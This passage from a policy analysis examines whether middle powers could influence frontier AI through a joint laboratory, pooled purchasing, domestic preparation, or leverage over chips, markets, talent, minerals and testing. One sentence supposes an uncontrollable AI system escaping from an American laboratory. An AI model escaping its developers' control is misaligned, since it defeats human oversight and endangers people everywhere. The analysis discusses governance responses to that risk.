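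Other states could obtain enough computing power to train a single model. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100 chips would need two years to perform 10²⁴ calculations. At that rate, 6,400 H100s would need six months to train a model requiring 10²⁶ calculations, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek-R1 required. The 6,400 chips would cost about $200 million at 2025 prices. The 170,000 processors planned for the Indonesian island of Batam could train the same model in about a week, even if they were no faster than H100s.

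A laboratory also needs staff, electricity, buildings and chips for experiments, many of which fail. If these raised the total cost tenfold, it would be $2 billion. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were on course to invest a combined total of more than $600 billion that year, much of it in data centres. The joint laboratory's $2 billion would be about a third of 1 per cent of that. So a few rich countries could afford to train a capable model, but matching the leading American companies in research and in serving hundreds of millions of users would cost far more.

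Other states might not need to match the United States and China. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, so a laboratory willing to stay two years behind could manage with roughly a ninth as much. A model two years behind would be poor protection against attackers with the latest one, but it would be much better than nothing for a tax office or a hospital that had just lost its AI supplier.

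Even a well-funded joint laboratory would have trouble getting chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips and is subject to American export law, so the laboratory would have to ask for American permission unless its members bought Chinese chips or waited years for their own. Members would also have to agree on where to put the machines, who could use the model for military work and whether to publish it. Europe has run shared laboratories successfully, including the particle-physics centre CERN, but CERN produces nothing its members might use against each other.

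The project could help or harm safety. It would add another developer near the frontier, and training with 10²⁶ calculations would be a hundred times the treaty's limit. But governments that had trained such a model themselves would be much harder to mislead about what these models can do.

### Pooling what they already have

Analysts at Brookings, Chatham House and Cambridge University's Bennett School have looked at cheaper ways for states to combine their strengths, through joint purchasing, common standards and specialisation. Few middle powers are major customers for an AI company on their own, but together they include many of its richest. If 15 health ministries demanded the same safety tests before buying a model, a developer could run the tests once and sell to all of them. That would give it a commercial reason to comply without any government having to threaten it.

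Members could also divide the work, as the testing institutes already do in their joint exercises. A country with cheap electricity, for example, could host the computers. Each member would then need something from the others, which would make leaving less attractive. This is a more modest aim than halting superintelligence or building a rival to the American models, and it can begin with two countries.

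Joint purchasing works best when suppliers can be replaced. A ministry can insist on a test if it has five adequate models to choose from, but it will probably accept the seller's terms if only one model can find the kind of software flaw it cares about. Common standards are similarly limited, because they influence products that companies want to sell widely but not models that a company keeps for its own research.

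#### Canada's attempts

Canada has tried harder than most states to turn this idea into diplomacy. At Davos in January 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Canada was working with like-minded democracies to avoid being "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the giant cloud companies. In February, Canada and Germany announced a Sovereign Technology Alliance to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers. Carney later proposed an international body for "technology stability".

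Other governments have been more willing to sign bilateral deals with Canada, as Germany and Britain did, than to build that body. Canada has instead become the most reliable supporter of other countries' projects, including the Nordic-led call and the Paris Call. No government is known to have committed money or staff to Carney's version.

Carney has also said different things to different audiences. In January he warned against dependence on the great powers, but at the G7 summit in June he reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition on AI. Both positions make sense for a country that sells most of its exports to the United States. But a government in Jakarta or Nairobi might reasonably wonder whether it was being invited to join a group of middle powers or one led by the United States.

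### The case for preparing at home

Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that nearly all of these efforts are misdirected. He thinks middle powers will not steer frontier development in the United States or China, and should spend their limited money and expertise on coping with the results.

Leicht argues that the European Union was able to shape American products through its privacy law because few politicians were watching while officials settled the details, and companies had adapted by the time anyone objected. AI, however, is now one of the most visible subjects in politics. Leicht expects that developers would ask the American government for help if a European rule became very burdensome, and the government could threaten retaliation. A future Democratic president would not welcome European control of American companies either.

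Leicht adds that the attempt does harm. It lets opponents in Washington dismiss safety rules as a foreign import, and it gives safety advocates in middle powers a reputation for using their own country's bargaining strength on everybody else's problem. Leicht credits the Conjecture and ControlAI plan with honesty about what real pressure would require, but calls it an all-in strategy with no way out and large rewards for deserters. The worked example above gives the same result.

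Other states can instead do a lot at home. Criminals may use AI against rich, poorly defended countries first, so those countries should invest in defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Middle powers also risk losing wages and tax revenue to American companies that they cannot tax. If AI caused mass unemployment, the United States could redistribute its AI industry's profits, but a country like Belgium would have no such profits to share. Governments that ignored this risk until their situation was desperate might lash out in ways that made the world more dangerous.

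Some dangers, however, may be too hard to defend against at home. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example, and warn that attackers may be ahead for a time even where defence eventually wins. If an uncontrollable AI system escaped from an American laboratory, good hospitals in Denmark would offer limited protection.

Preparing at home also depends on foreign policy more than the argument implies. A country that wants to repair its banking software needs access to restricted models, and negotiating for that access is foreign policy, even if it isn't global governance. A good testing institute both tells a government what to defend against and gives it something to offer in negotiations.

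The American record in 2026 is mixed evidence. Trump agreed to talk about guardrails with a foreign leader two months after ruling out a slowdown, so American policy can change. But that leader heads the one government whose technology Trump regards as a serious rival, which is closer to what Leicht would expect. Companies have been more flexible, and several American ones signed the Paris Call although their government did not.

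Leicht allows that middle powers might one day regain influence by forming a third centre of power on AI, if they first become strong. The disagreement with those who want to bargain now is therefore partly about whether to build strength or bargain first. The better order depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive. A ten-year plan to build up national strength is sensible if those systems are at least ten years away.

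### How much leverage do they have?

All of these plans depend on what middle powers can give or withhold.

| Source of leverage | Main holders outside the United States and China | What using it would cost | How soon a developer would feel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment and parts | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Lost exports and severe American or Chinese retaliation | Months for parts, years for new machines |
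| Market access | The European Union, Britain, Japan, India | Losing useful models, and possible tariffs | Months |
| Talent | Canada, Britain, France, India | High salaries, or limits on people's freedom to move | Years |
| Energy and sites | Norway, Canada, the Gulf states, Kazakhstan | Lost investment | Years |
| Minerals | Kazakhstan, Australia, Chile | Lost revenue, and customers who find other sources | Months, if there is no substitute |
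| Testing expertise | Britain, Singapore, Japan | Salaries and computing power | At the next release, if the developer cooperates |

#### Chipmaking

The Netherlands has the most leverage. Scher and colleagues note that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of those chips, and two or three companies, including South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, dominate the fast memory that AI chips need.

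A Dutch embargo on ASML's chipmaking machines would slow the growth in computing power over several years, and for longer if ASML also stopped servicing machines, but existing data centres would keep running. The Netherlands would lose much of the income from its most valuable industry. It also could not act alone for long, because ASML makes a vital component, the light source, in California. The Dutch have already refused to license the machines for export to China, but they did so with strong American encouragement.

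South Korea and Taiwan could act faster by withholding chips that data centres need. But both rely on the United States for their defence, and neither is likely to risk that over a dispute about testing. Leicht agrees that states in the chip supply chain have leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal". That seems right for an embargo against the United States, but a smaller request, such as a seat on a body that tracks chips, would carry much less risk.

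#### Markets and talent

Market access is more usable as leverage because the European Union already has a law on frontier models. The EU can fine a company without closing the market, and a company that has built a testing process for Europe has reason to use it elsewhere. Europe would suffer much more if a developer chose to leave, because European firms would then have to compete without its model. Smaller markets have little chance of using this leverage alone. A developer could ignore Norway, with its 5.6 million people, and lose too little revenue to concern its investors.

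A joint laboratory could become credible if a few hundred researchers moved to Montreal or Paris. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and the DeepSeek-V3 paper lists only 199 authors. Governments can offer researchers salaries, computing power and visas, but companies can offer higher salaries and more computing power, and no democracy could order its researchers home.

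#### Minerals and energy

China has shown that restricting mineral exports can give a state leverage. After the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Nearly a year and a half of bargaining later, the White House was still trying to bring shipments back to what it called appropriate levels. The restrictions worked because buyers had few other suppliers.

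Middle powers seldom hold such a position. Kazakhstan comes closest with its uranium, but American power stations keep stocks of fuel and most data centres run on electricity from many sources. If Kazakhstan cut off supplies, it would lose income at once and might not harm an AI company for years. Its planned gallium and tungsten plants will matter more because China dominates the supply of both metals, but Kazakhstan would then be helping the United States resist Chinese pressure rather than putting pressure on either country.

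Cheap energy attracts companies but gives the host country little control over them. If a government makes safety tests a condition for building a data centre, the company can build in another country instead. The government's bargaining position improves once the data centre is built, because power stations can't be moved. If Trump's statement about American data centres abroad became policy, host countries would lose many of their customers.

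#### Testing

Testing expertise is the least expensive source of influence, but it cannot compel anybody. Its value depends on being useful to the two powers. If Washington and Beijing exchange testing methods, each will suspect the other of choosing tests that flatter its own models. An institute in Singapore that both trust could run the same test on both countries' models. This would give Singapore a view into the talks that a state could not get by supplying uranium. But the institute would need access to the models, and it would lose the role if either side thought it was passing on secrets.

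The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would put themselves in great danger by imposing a chip embargo on the United States, but an American–Chinese agreement to limit AI would need their cooperation. Inspectors would have to follow each chip from the factory to the data centre, which would require access to the factories and machinery in those countries. If the two powers want a treaty, the three governments could ask for votes on its council before admitting inspectors.
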